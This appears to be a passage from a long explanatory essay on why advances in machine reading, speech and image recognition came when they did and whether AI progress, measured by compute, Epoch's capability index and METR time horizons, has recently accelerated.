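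Even an imperfect transcription can be useful when there are too many pages for people to read. iDNES.cz's *Více než 200 let ho nikdo nerozluštil* reports that researchers trained a program to read 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records from Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The program gets 88 to 94% of the characters right, depending on the volume, which is far worse than Gemini's result on English letters. But its transcriptions have revealed details of building work and the care of abandoned children, and the project's leader says that transcribing the pages by hand would have taken decades.

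General-purpose models took the top six places in Zhang and colleagues' test, ahead of every model designed for reading documents. Specialized training is still useful, though. *Quid est VERITAS?* describes CHURRO, a small vision-language model further trained on historical documents in 46 language groups. It was more accurate than commercial alternatives and cost far less to run. Since many researchers still train recognizers for particular collections, Gemini 3's result is not yet a breakthrough in the sense used here. Morgan's machine now exists for ordinary English letters, but not for every old ledger, crossed letter or doctor's note.

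## Why the gaps lasted as long as they did

Morgan's hope of a machine that could read a handwritten book took almost 60 years to come true. The other waits were shorter, but in most of the six episodes many years passed between the main idea and the result that depended on it. This table gives one key idea for each episode, with the data and hardware it needed. The number in brackets is how many years passed between each item and the result.

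| Task | Result | Key idea | Enabling data | Enabling hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed text | Software for about $1,000, 1989 | Program for any typeface, 1974 (15) | Small sets of sample characters | Desktop scanners, by 1984 (5) |
| Handwritten digits | Zip code network, 1989 | Layers of repeated feature detectors, 1980 (9) | Digits from US mail, 1988 (1) | Sun workstation, 1987 (2) |
| Speech | Deep network on Switchboard, 2011 | Neural network that estimates hidden states, about 1990 (21) | Switchboard recordings, 1992 (19) | Graphics processors with CUDA, 2006 (5) |
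| Photographs | AlexNet, 2012 | Convolutional network trained by backpropagation, 1989 (23) | ImageNet, 2009 (3) | Graphics processors with CUDA, 2006 (6) |
| Text | GPT-3, 2020 | Neural network that predicts words, 2003 (17) | A trillion words of web text, 2006 (14) | Nvidia V100 processors, 2017 (3) |
| Handwritten documents | Gemini 3, 2025 | Image patches as input to a transformer, 2020 (5) | Unpublished | Google's AI chips, no clear date |

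Only the speech and photograph results are clearly breakthroughs in the sense used here. Researchers working on text changed their methods over several years, and GPT-3 represents that change.

The lag between an idea and the system that used it depends heavily on which idea counts as the key one. AlexNet came 23 years after the zip code network, 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis on backpropagation, and in the same year as dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012. GPT-3's lag falls from 17 years to three if the key idea was the transformer. The hardware lags are all short, but researchers usually work on fairly new machines, so these lags would be short even if hardware had never held anyone back.

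### Computing power

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that can use more computation have always eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers keep choosing knowledge-based methods because they plan as if their computers will stay the same. On a fixed computer, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program, and it works for a few years. But if computing power doubles every two years, it grows fourfold during a four-year doctorate and about a thousandfold in 20 years. By then, a method that can use the extra power has overtaken the one that relied on knowledge.

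Sutton's first example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching huge numbers of possible moves on special hardware, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech, where hidden Markov models beat systems built on hand-written linguistic knowledge and neural networks later went further, and in vision, where learned features replaced SIFT.

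Speech fits this explanation best. By 1992 researchers had the Switchboard recordings and the idea of using a neural network to estimate hidden states. The successful network of 2011 had about 45 million weights, and its 309 hours of training audio contained about 111 million frames. At six operations per weight per frame, one pass through the audio takes about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations. At 5 million operations a second, the Bell Labs machine of 1995 would have needed about 190 years for that pass.

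Speech researchers had already faced such a gap with hidden Markov models. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that IBM's 5,000-word system of 1984 needed a mainframe running overnight to process one sentence. Three years later, IBM's Tangora handled 20,000 words on a personal computer with added processors.

Computing power explains much less about printed text. Computers became about 20 times faster in the decade when Tesseract lay unused, yet the revived program was only slightly more accurate. A faster computer helps only if the method can use the extra speed, and Sutton makes the same point about programs that depend on human knowledge.

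The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week or so in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed the convolutional network to recognize an object anywhere in the picture, and that learning this from scratch would have taken far more computation. People also choose the layers, the training procedure and the labels, so in his view the human work had only moved elsewhere.

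The zip code experiments support Brooks on this point. A fully connected network of about the same size made many more errors than the convolutional one. But Sutton's essay allows for convolution, and later systems have less structure built in. A transformer that reads an image as patches has to learn most of what a convolutional network has by design. Brooks also warned that the cost of computing made the approach unsustainable. Companies paid for it anyway, and GPT-4 took roughly 60 times as much training compute as GPT-3.

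### The hardware lottery

The available hardware was slow and also poorly suited to neural networks. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses that term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. An ordinary processor carries out instructions one at a time and fetches its data through a single channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so such a processor spends much of its time moving data back and forth.

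Researchers knew by the early 1980s that neural networks needed to run many calculations at once. Few people built suitable machines, partly because ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a specialized chip could soon fall behind. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years. Most of the specialized AI computers used in the 1980s were designed for logic programs instead. The few neural network chips had no consumer market to fund improvements.

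Software had the same bias. LISP and Prolog, the main AI programming languages until the mid-1990s, handled logical rules well but were awkward for neural networks. Researchers often had to write networks in lower-level languages, and convenient tools became common only in the 2000s.

The video game market eventually paid for the development of graphics processors, which were the right hardware for training neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

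Understanding AI reports that AlexNet's graphics cards trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Even if the ratio was only 100, the five or six days of training would have taken an ordinary processor about a year and a half. If their speed doubled every two years, ordinary processors would have needed another 13 years to catch up. Google could have used thousands of ordinary processors at once, but the professor and two students who built AlexNet could not.

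Nobody had planned this. Nvidia spent billions of dollars making its processors programmable for other uses, but demand was low at first. Its share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. If Nvidia had given up, AlexNet would probably have come later, even though the idea behind it would have been just as good.

The same bias may now protect current methods. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better handle rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining the whole text over several rounds. Hardware makers optimize for transformers, so researchers may neglect an alternative that would be better in the long run. Hooker concedes that such claims are hard to test, because nobody can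 see how an idea would have done on hardware that doesn't exist.

### Training data

The physicist and computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in 2016 that data mattered more than algorithms. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he listed six well-known advances and dated the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each:

| Advance | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|
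| Speech recognition at human level, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet names objects almost as well as people, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The averages are correct. The average gap between an algorithm and an advance was almost seven times as long as the gap between a dataset and an advance. Wissner-Gross suggested that old papers may already contain the right algorithms, which could be used once someone collects the data.

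The first row is wrong. Machines did not match people at spontaneous speech in 1994, and the dataset he names consisted of *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts read aloud. Three years later, the best word error rate on calls between friends and relatives was still above 50%. Microsoft could not reasonably claim to match professional transcribers on one telephone test until 2016.

Leaving out that row barely changes the average lags, which become 19.8 years from the algorithm and 2.6 years from the dataset. Replacing it with the 2011 Switchboard result makes them 20 and 5.3 years, which doubles the lag from the dataset.

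Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms and datasets differently, which is a more serious problem. He traced each algorithm back to an early ancestor, often describing the successful program as using a "variant" of it, but he dated some datasets by their latest version. Watson's lag is one year because its builders had updated their copy of Wikipedia and other texts the year before. Counting from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 would make the lag ten years. The Atari "dataset", packaged for researchers in 2013, consisted of games mostly from the late 1970s and 1980s.

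Short lags between datasets and advances would appear even if data made no difference. Suppose a field adopts a new dataset every five years, and its advances come at random times for unrelated reasons. On average, the newest dataset will be two and a half years old when an advance arrives, close to the 2.7 years in the table.

Finally, all six cases are successes. A fair test would start with datasets and count how many led to an advance within a few years. Highleyman's 1959 dataset of characters did not lead to one, and people had abandoned it by 1980. Switchboard took 19 years to lead to one. ImageNet looked like a failure at first. Its creators could present it only as a poster at a 2009 conference, and after two contests with small gains, Li wondered whether she had been wrong about it.

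Wissner-Gross's forecast held up better than his averages. He wrote in 2016 that existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardized exams within a few years, given the right data. GPT-4 passed one such exam, the MMLU, in 2023, but it relied on the transformer, which Google published a year after his essay, and used roughly 40 million times as much training compute as AlexNet.

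Jack Morris extends the argument to language models in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* (2025). He counts four breakthroughs and ties each to a source of data that researchers had not used at scale before:

- **Deep neural networks:** labelled photographs from ImageNet
- **Transformers:** text from the web
- **Training on human preferences:** people's judgments of answers
- **Reasoning models:** programs that check whether an answer is right

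He argues that the learning methods existed by the 1990s, and that if nobody had invented AlexNet or the transformer, some other network would have learned about as much from the same data. His main evidence is a group that spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it matched a transformer trained on the same text.

That comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because the group had a transformer to aim for and tried hundreds of changes to match it. The method made a large difference in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where AlexNet easily beat hand-designed programs given the same training photographs. Morris may still be right that another neural network would have done as well as AlexNet.

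His fourth case fits his argument worst. Programs that check arithmetic or run code had existed for decades before 2024. Researchers can use them to train a language model only if some of its attempts are right, because the model learns nothing from a set of attempts that all get the same score. They first needed a model good enough to solve some of the problems, and building one took enormous amounts of text and computation.

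The effects of data and method are easier to compare in speech recognition. On Switchboard, the deep network matched a Gaussian-mixture system trained on nearly seven times as much audio, so the new method helped at least as much as the extra data.

Computation can also produce data. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, recommends above all making the training set as large as possible. They enlarged theirs by adding distorted copies of handwritten digits. Each copy adds training time, so a group with slow computers has less usable data even if it starts with the same images.

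### Ideas that had to be found

In his 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton gave four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in 1986: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose bad starting weights, and they used the wrong kind of unit.

Comparing AlexNet with the zip code network roughly supports the first two reasons. AlexNet had far more training images, all of them much larger, and its training ran about four million times as fast. The other two reasons are missing ideas, which researchers could have written down without a large dataset or a fast computer.

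The size of a network's starting weights affects whether signals fade or grow as they pass through its layers. Suppose each unit multiplies 100 inputs by random weights, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. Because the terms partly cancel, the total is typically about √100, or 10, times as large as a single term. If the weights are around 0.05, the signal halves at every layer and is about a thousand times weaker after ten layers. If they are around 0.2, it doubles at every layer and is about a thousand times stronger after ten. At 0.1, the signal stays about the same size, and so do the corrections that backpropagation sends back through the layers.

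In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a rule for setting a network's initial weights. A better type of unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero when its total input is negative. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969, 43 years before AlexNet.

Researchers overlooked such simple remedies partly because small networks can work without them. A network with one middle layer trains reasonably well from poor starting weights, so the benefit of better ones shows up only in networks that took too long to train in 1989. When Karpathy reproduced the zip code network, he knew which later techniques to try.

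Layer-by-layer training on unlabelled data revived deep networks, but it turned out not to be what they most needed. In *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton presented it as the answer to both the shortage of labels and the difficulty of adjusting the weights. In his 2015 slides, he wrote that it was not necessary for adjusting the weights, though it still helped when labels were scarce. On Switchboard it had made little difference. Its greater effect was probably to give researchers a reason to try deep networks again.

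New ideas mattered more for progress on text. N-gram models and recurrent networks both had limits that more text could not remove. The transformer translated better than a leading Google system with about an eighth of the training compute. An eightfold reduction equals three doublings of computing power, or six years of growth at one doubling every two years. By that rough measure, the transformer brought large language models forward by several years, though more computation might eventually have produced something similar without it.

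### Funding and fashion

Histories of AI often describe two winters, one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. They usually attribute the first to the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey the field as an outsider, and he spent two months on it. He accepted that machines had made good progress on printed characters, but he judged handwriting "completely out of reach" and called the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech wholly wasted.

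Lighthill's main objection was that the number of possibilities a program has to check grows explosively as its task gets larger. This was an obstacle for programs that searched through combinations of facts. Hidden Markov models avoided it in speech recognition, and IBM and Carnegie Mellon were using them within a few years of Lighthill's report. Sixteen years after the report, the zip code network was reading handwritten digits.

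According to an introduction published with the Lighthill report, the report caused a loss of confidence in AI in Britain that lasted almost a decade. Its effect elsewhere is doubtful. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh points out that the AI group of the ACM, the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The field as a whole could grow while a few famous laboratories lost funding. Haigh adds that the Science Research Council had commissioned the report to justify ending support for one laboratory in Edinburgh. American laboratories faced a different problem, because Congress had restricted the defense research agency to work with a direct military purpose.

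The second winter was deeper. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect by interviewing specialists. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites as another cause the special computers that expert systems needed, which could not compete with cheap desktop machines. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

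This collapse did little harm to pattern recognition, because few people then thought of it as part of the same field. The leading AI textbooks of the period hardly mentioned neural networks, and one from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences. Speech research at the US defense agency went well while its other AI projects disappointed. The zip code network, the OCR contests in Nevada, Dragon's dictation software and the LSTM all date from the second winter, and in 1996 banks began installing the Bell Labs cheque reader in their back offices. Kurzweil's reading machine and Fukushima's neocognitron date from the first winter, if there was one.

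Separately, other machine learning researchers neglected neural networks around 2000. Support vector machines gave similar results on small datasets, required less trial and error, and had a clearer mathematical theory. In 2000 the organizers of the leading neural network conference noted that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted. According to Understanding AI, a student who took a Princeton course in 2008 still came away with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

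Programmable graphics processors arrived in 2006 and ImageNet in 2009, so the field had both for only three years before AlexNet. For speech, the recordings already existed, and the wait after 2006 was five years. Haigh quotes an account of how Hinton and two students worked with Microsoft in 2009 and within months matched a system that a large company had developed for over a decade. Such quick success suggests that someone could have done it a little sooner if more people had been trying.

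The unpopularity of neural networks may also have delayed some of the advances they depended on. If more researchers had been working on them, someone would probably have found the rule for setting starting weights before 2010, and Li might not have spent two years struggling to pay for ImageNet. But graphics processors improved because people bought video games, and ImageNet depended on search engines and on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon had launched only a couple of years before Li began. More enthusiasm for neural networks in 2000 would have done little to speed up the development of these technologies.

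### Which explanation fits which episode

For printed text, the price of hardware mattered more than its speed. Kurzweil's program could already read many typefaces in the 1970s, but most offices could not afford the machine. After scanners and computers became cheap, progress came from testing and small fixes. None of the four explanations accounts for much of that progress.

Handwritten digit recognition came soon after the methods it depended on. Three years after Rumelhart and his colleagues popularized backpropagation, the Bell Labs group combined it with repeated feature detectors. They needed only a small set of images and a workstation. The long wait came afterwards, because there was no larger dataset to train the same design on and no computer fast enough to do it.

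Limited computing power best explains most of the 21-year gap in speech. A lack of data cannot explain it, because the Switchboard recordings were already 19 years old when the gap ended. Poor starting weights and the neglect of neural networks may account for a few years after 2006, but the same groups overcame both at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

Photo recognition comes closest to an experiment on why the gaps lasted. In 2010 and 2011, teams had ImageNet but used hand-designed features, and they made little progress. In 2011, Cireşan's group had a fast convolutional network on graphics processors but used it on narrower tasks such as traffic signs, and most vision researchers kept their methods. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton combined the data and the hardware in 2012 to train AlexNet. A network of that size needed both, so it makes little sense to ask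 which contributed more. Hooker compares such cases to the happy families in the opening of *Anna Karenina*, which need many things to go right at once.

The idea and the hardware are hardest to separate in the case of text. Vaswani's group designed the transformer partly to suit the hardware of its day, by letting graphics processors work on all the words of a passage at once. Data had been plentiful for over a decade, but using more of it took more computation. By Hoffmann's formula, GPT-3's limited training text raised its loss by about 0.25, while its limited size raised it by only 0.06. More text was available on the web, but OpenAI had chosen to use its compute on a larger model.

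The most recent advance in reading handwriting is the least understood. Gemini 3 made less than half as many character errors as Gemini 2.5 on the 50 English documents, but Google has not published enough about the newer model's training data, training compute or design for outsiders to work out why.

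## Jumps or steady trends, and whether the pace has increased

AlexNet won its contest 23 years after the zip code network, and the win looked like a leap to most vision researchers. The size of the leap depends on how fast error rates had already been falling. AI Impacts, a group that studies how past technologies improved, measures jumps in years. It fits a trend to the earlier results and calculates how much longer that trend would have taken to reach the new one. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 points a year and a new result beats it by 12 points after one year, the trend would have needed six years to get there, so the new result is five years ahead. AI Impacts calls such a lead a discontinuity, and counts it as moderate at 10 years or more and large at 100 or more.

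### How far AlexNet was ahead

The winners of the ImageNet contest had top-5 error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, a drop of 2.4 percentage points. In 2012, AlexNet lowered the rate by another 9.4 points, to 16.4%. At 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of that pace.

A straight line is an odd trend for an error rate, because this one would have reached zero in about 2022 and then turned negative. It is more natural to expect errors to fall by a constant percentage each year. Another option is to expect steady growth in the number of images a program gets through per error, which was 3.55 in 2010, 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012. AlexNet's lead is longer on both of these measures:

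| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead | Years ahead if the 2010 winner had scored 27.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | −2.4 | −9.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Error rate, in percent | −8.5% | −36% | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Images per error | +0.33 | +2.22 | 5.7 | 10.1 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds these leads to 3, 4 and 6 years, all short of a moderate discontinuity. But there had been only two earlier contests, so the trend is based on a single year's change. If the 2010 winner had done one point better, every lead would have been nearly twice as long, and the longest would have passed ten years. If it had done one point worse, the leads would have shrunk to between 1.8 and 3.9 years. A one-point difference is not very meaningful, because the contest's categories changed in 2011.

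The winning error rate fell by 8.5% in 2011, by 36% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and by an average of 40% a year from 2012 to 2015. AlexNet's win therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than an isolated leap.

### How rare large jumps are

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) applied the same method to 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Ten events put a trend more than 100 years ahead of its earlier pace, and another five put a trend 10 to 100 years ahead. These counts exclude 48 events where the earlier trend was too short or too noisy to judge. AlexNet's lead was too small for either group.

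The clearest large jump was in explosives. Over about a thousand years, they had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful by weight. In 1945, nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. At the other extreme, Grace's trend for computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out.

About a third of the trends had at least one large jump, but only 1.4% of new data points were large jumps. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, since people had suggested many of these trends because they expected to find a jump. Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it does its main job. Error rates in pattern recognition are a measure of how well a system does its main job.

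Whether an advance looks like a jump can depend more on the choice of trend line than on the advance itself. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

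Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but the ImageNet results fit it.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who led a safety research team at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long disagreed about whether future AI will arrive in jumps. Christiano expects a worse version of any powerful AI to come first. He thinks that before a program can do brilliant research, another will do passable research, and companies will already be paying for it and improving it. He argues that when many people compete to improve a measure, they make each gain as soon as they can, so possible gains don't accumulate into a large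 jump. As a test of this view, he predicted in 2018 that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

Yudkowsky replies that crude early versions of a technology often attract little money and change nothing, until an improvement makes the technology useful and it replaces its rivals within a few years. In an example from Grace's survey, the first aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster as their range grew, so the first to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Yudkowsky also suspects that general intelligence has a threshold of this kind. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the argument that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" one, given how much DNA the two share.

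People on Christiano's side point to text prediction, where the transformer design made almost no visible difference on the Penn Treebank benchmark. The best perplexity among models trained only on the benchmark's own text fell from 78 in 2014 to about 54 in 2017, and all of those models were LSTMs. Transformer-XL, a transformer trained on the same text, also scored about 54 in January 2019. The next big drop, to 36, came a month later with GPT-2 and was due to a larger model and far more training text.

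Yudkowsky objects that a smooth perplexity curve doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. GPT-3's results support this. Its loss was close to what the scaling laws predicted from smaller models, but it got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next smaller model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than 10% right.

The disagreement is therefore partly about which quantity matters. Christiano's case is strongest for measures on which many well-funded teams already compete, and Yudkowsky's is strongest for abilities that nobody measured or sold until they worked.

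In 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He had thought the result about twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who was evenly split between their views should now favor Yudkowsky's by about 2 to 1.

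### The growth of training compute

The inputs to AI progress are easier to measure than abilities. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, and found that growth sped up sharply around 2010:

| Systems | Time for training compute to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | about 20 months | 1.5 times |
| 2010 to 2022 | about 6 months | 4 times |
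| Very large models, from late 2015 | about 10 months | 2.3 times |

The very large models grew more slowly because they started with 10 to 100 times the training compute of the rest. The systems described earlier show the same change. Training compute rose by a factor of about 7 million in the 23 years from the zip code network to AlexNet, or twofold a year, and then by a factor of about 40 million in the ten and a half years to GPT-4, or roughly fivefold a year. Compute grew faster than individual chips improved because laboratories bought many more chips and ran them for longer.

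This is the clearest acceleration in the period, but it is in spending and effort. Under the scaling laws, a language model's loss can fall at a steady rate while compute grows exponentially.

### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, and researchers call this algorithmic progress. To estimate it, they collect results from many years and fit a formula like Hoffmann's, modified so that a unit of compute counts for more the later the model was built. The rate at which that unit's value grows is their estimate of algorithmic progress.

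Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute a network needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, though the data are thin and the plausible range runs from 4 to 25 months. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models, using over 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They got a halving time of about eight months, with a range of 5 to 14. Halving the compute needed every eight months is equivalent to increasing compute 2.8-fold each year. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in actual compute, this gives models the equivalent of about 11 times more compute every year.

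Estimates like these suggest a steady stream of improvements. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements and had trouble finding them. By earlier estimates, methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when the group removed the main innovations from a small transformer one at a time, those innovations together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

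The group found most of the rest by comparing LSTMs with transformers at several sizes. The transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with model size. When the group extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the known innovations explained a gain of about 6,900 times. Most of it came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and much of the remainder came from the better balance of parameters and text that Hoffmann's group had found. This also weakens the argument from the Penn Treebank, because its training text is too small to be a good test of an advantage that appears at large scale.

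### How jumps in method add up to a smooth curve

A single invention can produce years of apparently steady progress if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design halves the compute needed at a small scale, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows tenfold about every 20 months, so efficiency appears to double in that time for as long as the growth lasts, even if nobody invents anything else.

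A new method can also start out about as good as the old one. In speech recognition, the deep network of 2011 beat the best older system, which had been tuned for years, by only one percentage point on the standard test. The change of method hardly shows on a chart of the best results, even though it was widely adopted. The new system was only beginning to improve, and within five years its successors had cut the error rate by almost two-thirds. AlexNet shows more clearly in its chart because it started with a lead of nine points.

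Averages smooth out jumps too. Suppose an index covers 20 skills, each of which jumps from 0 to 100% overnight. If two skills jump each year, the index rises by a steady 10 points a year. Someone who followed only the index would correctly predict its level next year, but not which two skills would jump.

Scoring rules can make a gradual change look sudden. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a four-digit sum right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 6% to 66%. This may partly explain why GPT-3's skill at addition seemed to appear suddenly. For a user who needs the whole answer, though, the change is still sudden.

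### The Epoch index

Because benchmarks become too easy within a few years, testing for acceleration requires a way to join them together. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−slope × (ability − difficulty)</sup>)

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with each of them. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from 2025, has 150.

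Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on this index and three other measures. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test.

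On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models like o1 and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which uses programming problems that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

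The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies train reasoning models on most, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Several other accelerating curves fitted the data nearly as well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The points on Epoch's scale have no natural size, and a line that is straight on this scale would curve on another, so "twice as fast" means twice as many of Epoch's points per year.

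### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the time a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since the model is usually several times faster than a person.

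| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, reports the same rate for the whole period from 2019. The length doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and in under three months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, although two models half a year apart are weak evidence of a trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's 2026 revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend. It predicts a return to a slower pace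 in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and once it takes up a large share of their compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

The time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 completes 12-hour tasks half the time, but at 80% success its limit is a little over an hour. METR says the trends at the two success rates are very similar.

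METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a score that a program can calculate. The people timed on them were new to the material, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the length of the tasks AI could complete differed greatly between domains.

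The measure is also close to the limit of what it can reliably estimate. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The last update on its page is from May 2026, so the measure can't show whether growth continued at the same pace through the second half of the year.

### Measurements inside the companies

From August to October 2026, METR also studied Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and it published its assessment on November 5. thezvi quotes the main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR itself estimated that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3.

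The unreleased models matter to the result because, according to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that one of them, Claude Mythos, was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

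OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% higher than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. This smaller change is compatible with Anthropic's larger one because Epoch's period starts after the first reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's baseline goes back to March 2024 and includes slower months.

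METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

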